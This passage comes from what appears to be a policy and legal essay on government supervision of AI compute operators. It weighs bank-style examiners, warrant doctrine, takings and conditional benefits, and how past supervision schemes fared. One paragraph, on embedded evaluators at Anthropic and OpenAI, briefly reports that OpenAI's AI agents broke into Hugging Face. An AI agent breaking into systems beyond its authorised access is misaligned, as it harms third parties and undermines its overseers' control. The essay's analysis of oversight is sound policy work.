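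This is a good argument for licensing operators that also develop models, but a weaker one for licensing a data center landlord with no stake in its tenants' research. Regulators would also need milder penalties than revoking a license, because revocation would hurt innocent customers too.

### Examiners on site

Bank supervision gives some idea of how large a permanent team might be. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest US bank groups. The OCC stations its own examiners at the biggest national banks, so some groups have more than one team. British regulators generally don't keep staff in bank offices, since they can do most of the work remotely. Much of that work is reading the reports that large banks submit, some of them daily.

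Banks pay for their own supervision. The OCC charges national banks regular fees based mainly on their assets, and the Federal Reserve bills the largest bank groups for the cost of overseeing them. If an examiner of compute operators cost $300,000 a year including overhead, a team of 20 would cost $6 million. A company that spends billions on data centers could easily afford that. It would probably object more to the time its engineers spent answering questions, and to having officials in the room when it discussed a new customer or a security problem.

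The data center might not be the best place to base such a team. Someone has to visit to count chips and test the locks, but examiners can read logs from elsewhere, and the managers who decide which customers to accept usually work at headquarters.

### Orders to stop

Egan and Heim want the government to be able to direct an operator to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues would extend this power to training runs that exceed an approved size and to models that are already causing harm. They note that it would need new legal authority, clear rules on when officials could use it and a way for customers to appeal.

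Operators can already cut off a customer, so a shutdown order would be technically easy to carry out. If a customer rents 60,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a one-week pause costs the operator about $20 million in rent, unless the contract makes the customer pay anyway. The disruption depends on what the chips are being used for. A developer in the middle of training can save its progress and continue later, but if the chips run a service that a hospital uses, the hospital loses it immediately. Customers would therefore want to know who could order a shutdown and how quickly they could challenge it.

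Some proposals would take the decision away from the operator. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe chips that would stop working after a fixed number of operations or without a valid license. They want an international system that can prevent dangerous training runs, and they acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready.

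### Permission as the only benefit

An operator would still need a reason to comply. For developers, Wills proposes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports and could request documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices, but if they found a serious risk they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

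This is a conditional prohibition. Its only benefit is permission to do something the developer could do freely before the law passed. A driving license works the same way. A bank charter is also a permission, but it makes the bank eligible for deposit insurance and central-bank lending, which the bank couldn't provide for itself. A developer that refused Wills's terms would have to stop training large models or train them in another country.

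A government could adapt the model to operators by forbidding anyone to run a cluster above a certain size without supervision. But in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full article behind the proposal, Wills argues that supervision is appropriate only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, and where the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials so much discretion. By that test, registration and basic customer checks don't need supervisors, because a government can set out who must file what in an ordinary rule. The case for supervision is stronger when officials can't specify in advance what they are looking for, as in an examination of a site's security.

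Wills also warns that supervisors may defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, and that hackers may target the information supervisors collect. The hacking risk would be particularly serious with compute operators, because a single agency could hold the locations, customer lists and security weaknesses of every large AI data center in the country.

### Evaluators the companies invited in

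Without any such law, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, the companies committed to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the underlying problem, which had arisen much earlier in development.

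Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

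In October Anthropic went further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Evaluators on a lower tier need the company's approval to publish.

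UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to stationing examiners at the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned a team more than twice that size to a single large bank group. More importantly, METR can only publish what it finds, while a bank examiner can require changes.

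In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

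Contact between employees and outside evaluators has already caused a dispute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Bank examiners can put employees under oath, so they don't depend on management to choose witnesses.

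The companies received no public privilege for admitting evaluators, only expert advice and, if the reports are favorable, some public credibility. They were also under pressure. Both had signed a voluntary White House accord on outside assessment in late September, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over safety failures the week of its announcement. So AI companies will accept some outside scrutiny without a government benefit, at least while they can choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms.

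These are also cases of developers letting outsiders study their models, whereas an examiner of a compute operator would need customer records above all. Anthropic did not give even METR access to customer data.

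## Checking whether the law allows supervision without a benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose their evaluators and negotiate terms because no law required them to admit any. Congress could pass such a law for compute operators, and it could probably make them register, identify their customers and file factual reports without offering anything in return. It would have more trouble making operators admit examiners without warning or give examiners permanent desks. The main obstacles are the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which makes the government pay for private property it takes. An operator that accepts a benefit on agreed terms gives up some of these objections, but courts limit what a government can ask for in exchange.

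### The power to visit a corporation

Governments have long claimed visitorial power, the right to inspect the corporations they create. The reasoning resembles the charter bargain. The state gives a corporation its existence and advantages such as limited liability, which limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. In return, the state may inspect the corporation's books to check whether it is following its charter.

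The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). An officer of a licorice company had refused to give its papers to a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade. The Court held that a corporation, unlike a person, can't withhold papers because they might incriminate it. New Jersey had chartered the company, but the Court let the federal government use a similar power to enforce its own laws on interstate commerce. A corporation still keeps some protection from searches, whatever its charter says. The Court found this demand unreasonably broad because it covered letters from more than a dozen other companies, going back to the firm's founding.

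*Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) distinguished visitorial power from ordinary law enforcement. A supervisor with visitorial power can look through a company's books without first accusing it of anything, and federal law generally reserves that power over national banks to federal officials. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for nonpublic lending data to check for racial discrimination. The Court held that New York could sue a bank for breaking state law, but that its attorney general couldn't demand the bank's records on his own authority.

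This power gives the federal government little extra help with compute operators. Amazon has an ordinary corporate charter from Delaware and Microsoft has one from Washington State, and neither needed a special charter to run data centers. A state could add inspection duties to its corporate law, but a company that disliked them could reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in 2024, moving from Delaware to Texas. Congress could create a federal charter for compute operators, but *Hale* suggests that the Fourth Amendment would still apply.

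### When an examiner needs a warrant

In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Nobody had complained, and the owner refused to let him in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It rejected the government's argument that businesses in interstate commerce were used to federal regulation, because accepting it would have removed the warrant requirement for nearly the whole economy.

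Inspectors can get this kind of warrant fairly easily. They don't have to suspect a violation if they can show they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one based on industry and time since the last visit. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the business, so the visit can still be a surprise.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. It explained the exception most fully in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard and asked for his license and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied the identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, found that some were stolen and arrested him. New York law allowed such inspections without a warrant, and the Court upheld the law.

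The Court first decided that vehicle dismantling was closely regulated. Dismantlers needed a license, had to keep detailed records and faced criminal penalties. The state had added its inspection rule only in 1979, but the Court saw the business as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had inspected for at least 140 years. It then required three things of the inspection law:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
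2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law must replace the protection of a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The Court found that New York met all three conditions. Car theft was a serious problem, and stolen parts passed through junkyards so quickly that police needed to make surprise inspections. The law also gave owners notice that officers would inspect regularly, during business hours, and would look at particular records and vehicles.

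The Court read this exception much more narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hotelkeepers no chance to object before facing punishment.

The majority noted that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It reasoned that hotels weren't inherently dangerous, though criminals could misuse them, as they could almost any business. Ordinary licenses and sanitary rules didn't make hotels closely regulated either. If they did, the majority wrote, it would be hard to think of a business outside the exception. The majority cited a brief from Google in support. Google is now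 one of the largest compute operators and would presumably make the same argument about data centers.

Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine. Lower courts have still allowed warrantless inspections in other industries. Open Casebook lists food and drug inspections among the kinds that several federal appeals courts had accepted without warrants. Midpage's *Phillip Killgore v. City* describes a later ruling that *Patel* did not prevent a city from inspecting massage businesses without warrants. State constitutions can be stricter, and New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

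### Applying the test to a data center

A data center that stores photographs and runs payroll software looks much more like a hotel than a coal mine. It needs building and environmental permits, but so do many other businesses, and its customers can use it for good or harmful purposes. A court would probably reject a law that declared every data center closely regulated.

A law limited to clusters that can train the most capable AI models would have a better chance in court. In an earlier mining case, the Court said it would be absurd if inspectors could never enter a new industry without a warrant because the regulation was recent, and gave nuclear power as an example. Congress could use that comment to argue that a new danger justifies a new inspection system. An operator would answer that a reactor is inherently dangerous, while a cluster is dangerous only if someone builds or steals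 a dangerous model. I doubt judges would settle this without detailed evidence from Congress about the harm.

Congress could easily show a substantial interest, since the theft of a dangerous model could harm many people. It would have more trouble showing that inspectors can't work with warrants. Fifty thousand chips fill several thousand heavy servers, and nobody can hide those overnight as a junkyard might hide a stolen engine. An operator could delete logs in minutes, but Los Angeles made a similar argument about guest registers and lost. The Court replied that police could get a warrant without notifying the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing. Congress could also require operators to store logs in a form that reveals any changes.

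The limit on inspectors' discretion is the hardest requirement for bank-style supervision to meet. A law could require examiners to visit each large cluster four times a year, during working hours, to count chips, test locks and compare customer records with the register. That resembles the mine inspections the Court has approved. But supervisors want to follow up whatever worries them, including problems nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. A law that gives them more freedom to do this is less like a warrant.

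A benefit would help the government because an operator could consent to inspection in exchange for it, and consent is a separate exception to the warrant rule. In a case about a pawnbroker who sold guns, the Court stressed that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect his records and stock. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and the Court held that he had given up his claim to privacy in records about those contracts. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. An operator that signed similar terms in return for a public contract would have little ground to object to an examiner who kept to them.

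### Letting operators object first

The government can demand most records without relying on the closely regulated exception or offering a benefit. Under *Patel*, an agency can demand documents as long as the business can ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. The usual tool is an administrative subpoena, a written demand that the agency issues itself. In a 2002 report, the Justice Department counted about 335 such powers across the federal government.

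Suppose an agency subpoenas an operator's rental records to find out who rented more than 10,000 chips last quarter. Most operators would probably comply, since the request is narrow. An operator that thought the agency was looking for commercial secrets could ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand, and it would owe no fine while the judge decided. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may ask for information just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant.

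In *Patel*, the Court also left in place the part of the Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels keep the register. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. Together these cases give Congress a firm basis for requiring the customer checks that Egan and Heim propose.

Customers would have less power to object than the operator. The Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over account records held by the bank. A developer would probably face the same problem if it tried to stop an operator from handing over bills and chip counts. It would have stronger protection for its code, data and model weights, which it owns even when they are stored on rented machines.

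Review before compliance works less well for a permanent team, whose members want to ask follow-up questions every day. Placing a team in the building could also count as a taking of property. California once let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking of the farmers' right to keep people out, so the state owed them compensation. It added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, especially where a business agrees to them to get a permit, license or registration.

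Quarterly visits to check a data center's security should fit that description. An order to house ten officials indefinitely is more doubtful, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on such an order for a company without a license. Bank examiners and the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants work at licensed businesses.

### When officials learn trade secrets

An examiner could learn how an operator cools its chips, how it connects them and what it charges its biggest customers. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) summarizes the Supreme Court decision that the Fifth Amendment protects such trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Few other cases come as close to the idea of a benefit in exchange for disclosure.

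Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them. Registration required safety data that cost millions of dollars to produce. The EPA could use some of the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some to the public. Monsanto argued that this was a taking.

The U.S. Supreme Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so later disclosure could be a taking. After 1978 companies had notice from the law of how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto still submitted data to get the economic advantages of registration, and the Court held that such a voluntary exchange "can hardly be called a taking".

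Before 1972 the pesticide law had no provision on disclosure, and the majority thought that a heavily regulated industry had no good reason to expect secrecy in those years. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in a separate opinion, pointing out that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, when the majority thought Monsanto could expect secrecy. By her reasoning, a government that had merely regulated an AI operator for years would have a weaker claim to the operator's secrets than one that had set out the terms in advance.

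Marvin and Laura Horne grew and handled raisins. To keep prices stable, a federal program made growers set aside part of their crop for the government, sometimes without payment. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that they had chosen to enter the raisin market and could have sold their grapes for wine. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) explains that the Court rejected this argument because selling produce across state lines was not "a special governmental benefit" that the government could withhold until growers gave up their constitutional rights.

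Registration, too, was only permission to sell a product, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile. The Court in *Horne* relied partly on the difference in danger between the products. According to *Takings Clause*, a lawyers' summary of the case, it remarked that raisins are a healthy snack and not dangerous pesticides. The property also differed, since the government took the Hornes' raisins, while Monsanto still had its data after the agency copied it.

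Suppose an operator has spent $200 million working out how to connect and cool 100,000 chips in one building, and Congress requires it to file the design with a federal agency. If examiners read the design and keep it confidential, the operator still has its secret and probably has no claim. If the agency gives the design to competitors so they can improve their own security, the operator may lose much of what it paid for.

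If an operator files its design and gets only permission to keep renting out chips, it will cite *Horne* and describe computing as an ordinary product. The government will cite *Monsanto* and describe large clusters as dangerous. The government's position is much stronger if the operator filed the design to get an earlier grid connection, under terms that allowed the agency to share it, because the operator then received something beyond the right to do business and knew the design could be shared.

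Danger alone may not be enough to justify supervision without a benefit. A Massachusetts law once required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as an uncompensated taking. Massachusetts had argued that companies accepted disclosure by selling there, but the lead opinion didn't regard permission to sell a legal product as a sufficient benefit. A court that followed this reasoning would be skeptical of the conditional ban that Wills proposes for AI developers, at least if supervisors could publish what they learned.

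Pesticide registration has also become more valuable, because it now gives a company some protection from lawsuits as well as permission to sell. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 7–2 in June 2026 that federal pesticide law displaces state claims over missing warnings on the weed killer Roundup. Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* notes that the majority thought manufacturers' reporting duties and EPA monitoring could deal with new safety evidence.

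A taking doesn't necessarily stop a disclosure program, because the usual remedy is payment. But if ten operators each lost a secret worth $200 million, the government could owe $2 billion. It could avoid most of this risk by limiting who sees the information. An operator also can't give up secrets that belong to its customers. A developer that rents from the operator received no grid connection and hasn't agreed to any exchange, so the operator would have to put the disclosure terms into its rental contracts.

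### Reports that require an opinion

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies already file tax returns and accident reports, and a duty to report the number of chips in a building would be just as routine. Courts examine laws more closely when they make a company express a view.

A California law on children's privacy required companies to report on how features of websites that children were likely to use might harm them. Companies had to give these reports to the state on request, and the state would keep them confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and act as censors for the state.

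A compute operator could raise a similar objection if it had to state whether each customer's model might endanger the public. It would have a weaker case against having to report the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. Examiners could then write their own assessment of the danger.

A benefit lets the government ask for somewhat more than it otherwise could, but only within the program it is paying for. Congress had required groups that received federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded work. Similarly, a government that paid for secure data centers could ask for a security assessment, but it couldn't require the operator to endorse the government's AI policy.

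### Whether the agency has the power to ask

A demand that meets every constitutional test still needs a legal basis. The Commerce Department's two proposals from 2024 show how far an administration can get without a new statute.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The rule was also meant to let the department restrict access by certain foreign customers and to make cloud companies report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks (National Law Review). Companies that disobeyed would face civil and criminal penalties (Fenwick, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other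 Requirements*).

The proposal did include one benefit. The department could exempt a cloud company from the identity checks if the company had a good enough program for detecting and preventing abuse. The exemption would cost the government nothing, because it would relieve the company of a burden that the same rule created.

Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposed rule to Trump's January 2021 order and Biden's 2023 order. Trump later revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI-training reports but left his own order on customer checks in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry with text from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not final.

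The 2021 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Act can support checks on a customer in Singapore, but not on a Texas company that rents chips from a Virginia company when no foreign interest is involved.

In September 2024 the department proposed a second rule, which would have required quarterly reports from domestic companies that planned to train models or acquire clusters above the thresholds in Biden's order. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial capacity for national defense. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order the rule was based on.

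The Defense Production Act lets the President require reports, examine records and inspect premises as needed to administer the act. An occasional survey of the country's AI capacity fits that purpose. A permanent program to supervise the safety of data centers would stretch that authority, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made broad readings of statutes riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress for agency actions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

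Bank supervisors can rely on broader language. Menand cites a 1979 appeals court opinion that Congress meant the banking agencies to define unsafe practices, and that courts should read this discretion generously. Banks rarely sue, but they have argued that private supervision conflicts with due process and transparency. In 2020 the agencies proposed a rule saying that supervisory guidance creates no binding obligations. A new agency for compute operators would probably face these objections from the start, without the long relationship that discourages banks from suing.

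A supervisor would also need clear authority to order a workload stopped. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld inspectors' power to order an immediate halt to dangerous mining. A mining company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Congress could write similar terms for data centers, though five days is a long time for a hospital whose software has stopped working. Congress wouldn't have to offer operators a public benefit in exchange for this power, but the law would need to define the emergency and provide a fast appeal.

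### Limits on what a government can ask for in exchange

If Congress can't impose a duty directly, it may try to attach the duty to a benefit. Courts sometimes forbid the government from demanding that someone give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, and a forbidden demand of this kind is called an unconstitutional condition. Courts have never applied one test to every right and benefit, so the result depends partly on what the government is offering.

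The closest case on inspections is *Wyman v. James* (1971), which involved welfare. Barbara James, a mother in New York, refused to let a caseworker visit her home, and the city moved to end her payments. The Supreme Court upheld the visits as a condition of receiving welfare. It didn't consider the visit a search in the usual sense, and thought it reasonable in any case. Refusing was not a crime, although James would lose the money. A wealthy company needs a tax credit less than a family needs its basic income, so the government could probably withdraw the credit if the company refused inspections.

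Courts are stricter about land. When the Nollan family wanted to replace a small beach house in California with a larger one, officials insisted they let the public walk across their beach. The officials said the new house would block the view from the street. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Court found no link between this problem and the condition, which would help only people already on the beach, who could see the ocean anyway. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the effects of the project. An Oregon city had asked a store owner to give up land for a bicycle path, but hadn't shown that the path would offset the extra traffic from her larger store.

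*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a man who had to pay $23,420 toward roads before he could put a manufactured home on his land. A California court had exempted the fee from the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests because elected legislators had set it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption but didn't decide whether a fee set for a whole class of projects needs the same individual justification as a demand on one owner.

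A county could therefore ask a new data center to let an inspector test its diesel generators once a quarter, because the generators affect the neighbors' air. If the county also wanted to read customer contracts, it would need to link them to some effect of the building, and it's hard to see what effect that would be. A federal license to run a very large cluster would have a closer link to customer records, since the license would exist to control who uses such clusters and for what.

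It isn't clear how widely the land-use tests apply. They developed around building permits, where a local government could otherwise use its control of construction to demand land or money for little in return. *Cedar Point* applied the same two ideas, link and proportion, to inspections attached to licenses and registrations, and suggested that reasonable safety inspections would pass easily. It didn't address whether the tests cover access to computer records or conditions on a subsidy. A careful drafter would write conditions that meet the tests anyway, because a condition with an obvious link to its benefit is also easier to defend under looser tests.

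Some benefits have their own constitutional limits. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, for example. Opponents of the nuclear industry's liability cap also challenged it as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power* (1978).

### What Congress can require and what an agency must ask for

The table gives a rough legal forecast for each demand. The forecasts assume that Congress writes a clear law about large AI clusters and that no agency already has the power to make these demands.

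| Demand | Congress acting without a benefit | An agency relying on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Register clusters | Very likely valid | Can accept voluntary filings |
| Identify customers and keep records | Very likely valid | Can put the duty in a contract |
| Report facts | Likely valid, but required opinions are vulnerable | Can ask for broader assessments tied to the benefit |
| Hand over records | Likely valid if the operator can object first | Can agree on routine access |
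| Admit inspectors | Likely valid with warrants, uncertain without them | Can agree on unannounced visits |
| House permanent examiners | Uncertain, and may require compensation | Can agree on terms and duration |
| Let officials share trade secrets | May require compensation | Can set disclosure terms in advance |
| Stop a workload | Likely valid in emergencies with a fast appeal | Can agree on a contractual right to suspend service |

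Consent helps an agency most with unannounced visits, permanent examiners and access to trade secrets, which are also the demands that operators would most dislike. But the agency needs legal authority both to grant a benefit in return and to make it conditional on accepting those demands. An electricity regulator whose statute covers prices and reliability, for instance, would have trouble making a grid connection depend on access to AI customer records, even if the operator agreed.

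## Checking whether supervision without a benefit survives politically

Congress can repeal a supervision law that the courts would uphold, and a new president can appoint officials who don't want to use it. Governments have tried several times to examine large companies without giving them anything like a bank's privileges, and these attempts suggest how compute operators might respond. The table compares five of these attempts with a program in which the government offered investment banks a benefit and let them leave.

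| Case | Demand | Offer | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US nonbank financial firms, from 2013 | Federal Reserve supervision | None | Sue, shrink or persuade a later administration | The last of four firms got out in 2018 |
| US payment apps, 2024 | Examination by a consumer agency | None | Sue, lobby or drop the product | All over by May 2025 |
| US investment banks, 2004–2008 | Supervision of the whole group | Lighter capital rules, easier access to Europe | Withdraw | Closed during the financial crisis |
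| Technology suppliers to US banks, since 1962 | Examination of their services to banks | None, but banks are good customers | Stop serving banks | Still in force |
| Technology suppliers to EU finance, since 2025 | Information, inspections and fees | None, but access to financial customers | Stop serving them | Regulators named 19 suppliers |
| Technology suppliers to British finance, since 2025 | Tests, incident reports and inspections | None, but access to financial customers | Stop serving them | The Treasury had named nobody by January 2026 |

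### Four financial firms that got out

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can put nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, and it has done so four times. It designated the insurer AIG and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, in July 2013, followed by two more insurers, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

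The law directed the Federal Reserve to set capital and liquidity requirements for these companies and make them plan for their own failure, but offered them no benefit in return. Some lenders may have taken designation as a hint that the government would rescue the company, which could have lowered its borrowing costs, but MetLife didn't think this advantage was worth having.

MetLife had spent more than a year trying to avoid designation. It met the council's staff 12 times and sent them over 21,000 pages, then lost the vote 9–1 and sued. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a federal judge canceled the designation for two reasons (Collyer, 2016). The council had published guidance saying it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, then departed from that guidance without admitting the change. It had also refused to consider what supervision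 would cost MetLife, although the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the standards for insurers and nobody knew the cost.

Collyer agreed that the law covered MetLife, and she didn't say that the government owed the company a benefit. A more careful council could have tried again. Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that the Obama administration planned to appeal and that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling. The Trump administration settled the case in January 2018, which left MetLife free of the added supervision.

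Business Insurance (2016) noted that neither AIG nor Prudential had gone to court. The council released both anyway, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, after the change of administration. It had already released GE Capital in 2016, after the company sold most of its business. In 2023, under President Biden, the council made designation easier again but named no new company.

A company that wanted to leave supervision had to win only once, in court or with a new administration, while the Federal Reserve needed support from every administration. Designation also singled out a few rich companies, and each had good reason to fight because its competitors didn't carry the same burden. A law that named the five largest compute operators would create the same incentive, but covering every cluster above a certain size would reduce it.

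### Payment apps

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the same 2010 law created, can examine the larger companies in some consumer finance markets. In November 2024 it issued a rule extending these examinations to payment apps that handled more than 50 million transactions a year, and it expected the rule to cover seven companies. Large banks with similar services already had federal examiners, so the rule would have treated competitors more alike.

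The rule took effect on 9 January 2025, eleven days before Donald Trump returned to office. Congress canceled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent regulation. The Senate voted 51–47 and the House 219–211, and Trump signed the repeal on 9 May. The bureau can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law authorizing it.

A separate decision freed Google from supervision. In December 2024 the bureau announced an order to supervise Google's payments subsidiary, using its power to single out companies whose conduct may put consumers at risk. The bureau based the order largely on customers' complaints about fraud and mistaken transactions. Google sued the same day and pointed out that it had already closed the US version of the app at issue. The bureau's new leaders withdrew the order in May 2025.

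Google could sue the CFPB with little risk because it needed very little from the agency. A bank that sues its supervisor may soon need the same agency's permission for a merger. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, observes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that banks may address supervisors' concerns much more diligently around the time of a merger application. A compute operator with Google's legal resources that needed nothing from its supervisor could also sue with little risk.

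### Investment banks that could leave

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock and bond markets, tried an explicit exchange. It oversaw the brokerage subsidiaries of five big investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. It could not force the parent companies to accept supervision, so it offered them easier capital rules if they did.

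A broker normally has to subtract a safety margin from the value of its securities before counting them as capital. If it holds $100 million of bonds and the margin is 5 percent, it can count only $95 million. The SEC let the five firms calculate the margin with their own risk models, and expected this to cut the deductions by about 40 percent on average. In return, SEC staff could examine each firm's whole corporate group.

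European law gave the banks another reason to join. The EU had begun to require that someone supervise any large financial group operating there as a whole, to a standard similar to the EU's own. An investment bank that refused the SEC's offer might have had to reorganize its European business or accept a European supervisor. The program was voluntary under American law, but the European requirement made it harder to refuse, and all five banks joined.

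None of the investment banks in the SEC's voluntary supervision program survived 2008 as an independent investment bank. Bear Stearns collapsed in March, and the SEC's inspector general later found that the bank had met the program's capital and liquidity standards. SEC staff had noticed how heavily Bear Stearns had invested in mortgages but hadn't made it cut back. Lehman went bankrupt in September, and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program that month and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

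Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. No bank had left the program before the crisis, and Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory supervision, failed in the same month as Lehman. The SEC also had a small team with little experience of judging whether a financial group was sound. But its staff did have little leverage. If they pushed a bank too hard, it could withdraw, and taking away the easier capital rules might have frightened the bank's lenders and caused the failure the staff wanted to prevent.

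Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley then made a different exchange. The Federal Reserve had begun emergency lending to investment banks in March 2008 and had stationed its own staff there. In September the two firms became bank holding companies, accepting permanent Federal Reserve supervision in return for more secure access to its lending. They probably wouldn't have agreed to those terms in 2004, when they could still borrow easily from private lenders.

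### Cloud companies already have examiners

The best evidence that supervision can last without a public privilege comes from some compute operators. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal agencies can examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. Congress was thinking of firms that processed checks and kept accounts, but the law also covers a cloud company that runs a bank's software. In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data center in Virginia, according to the Wall Street Journal.

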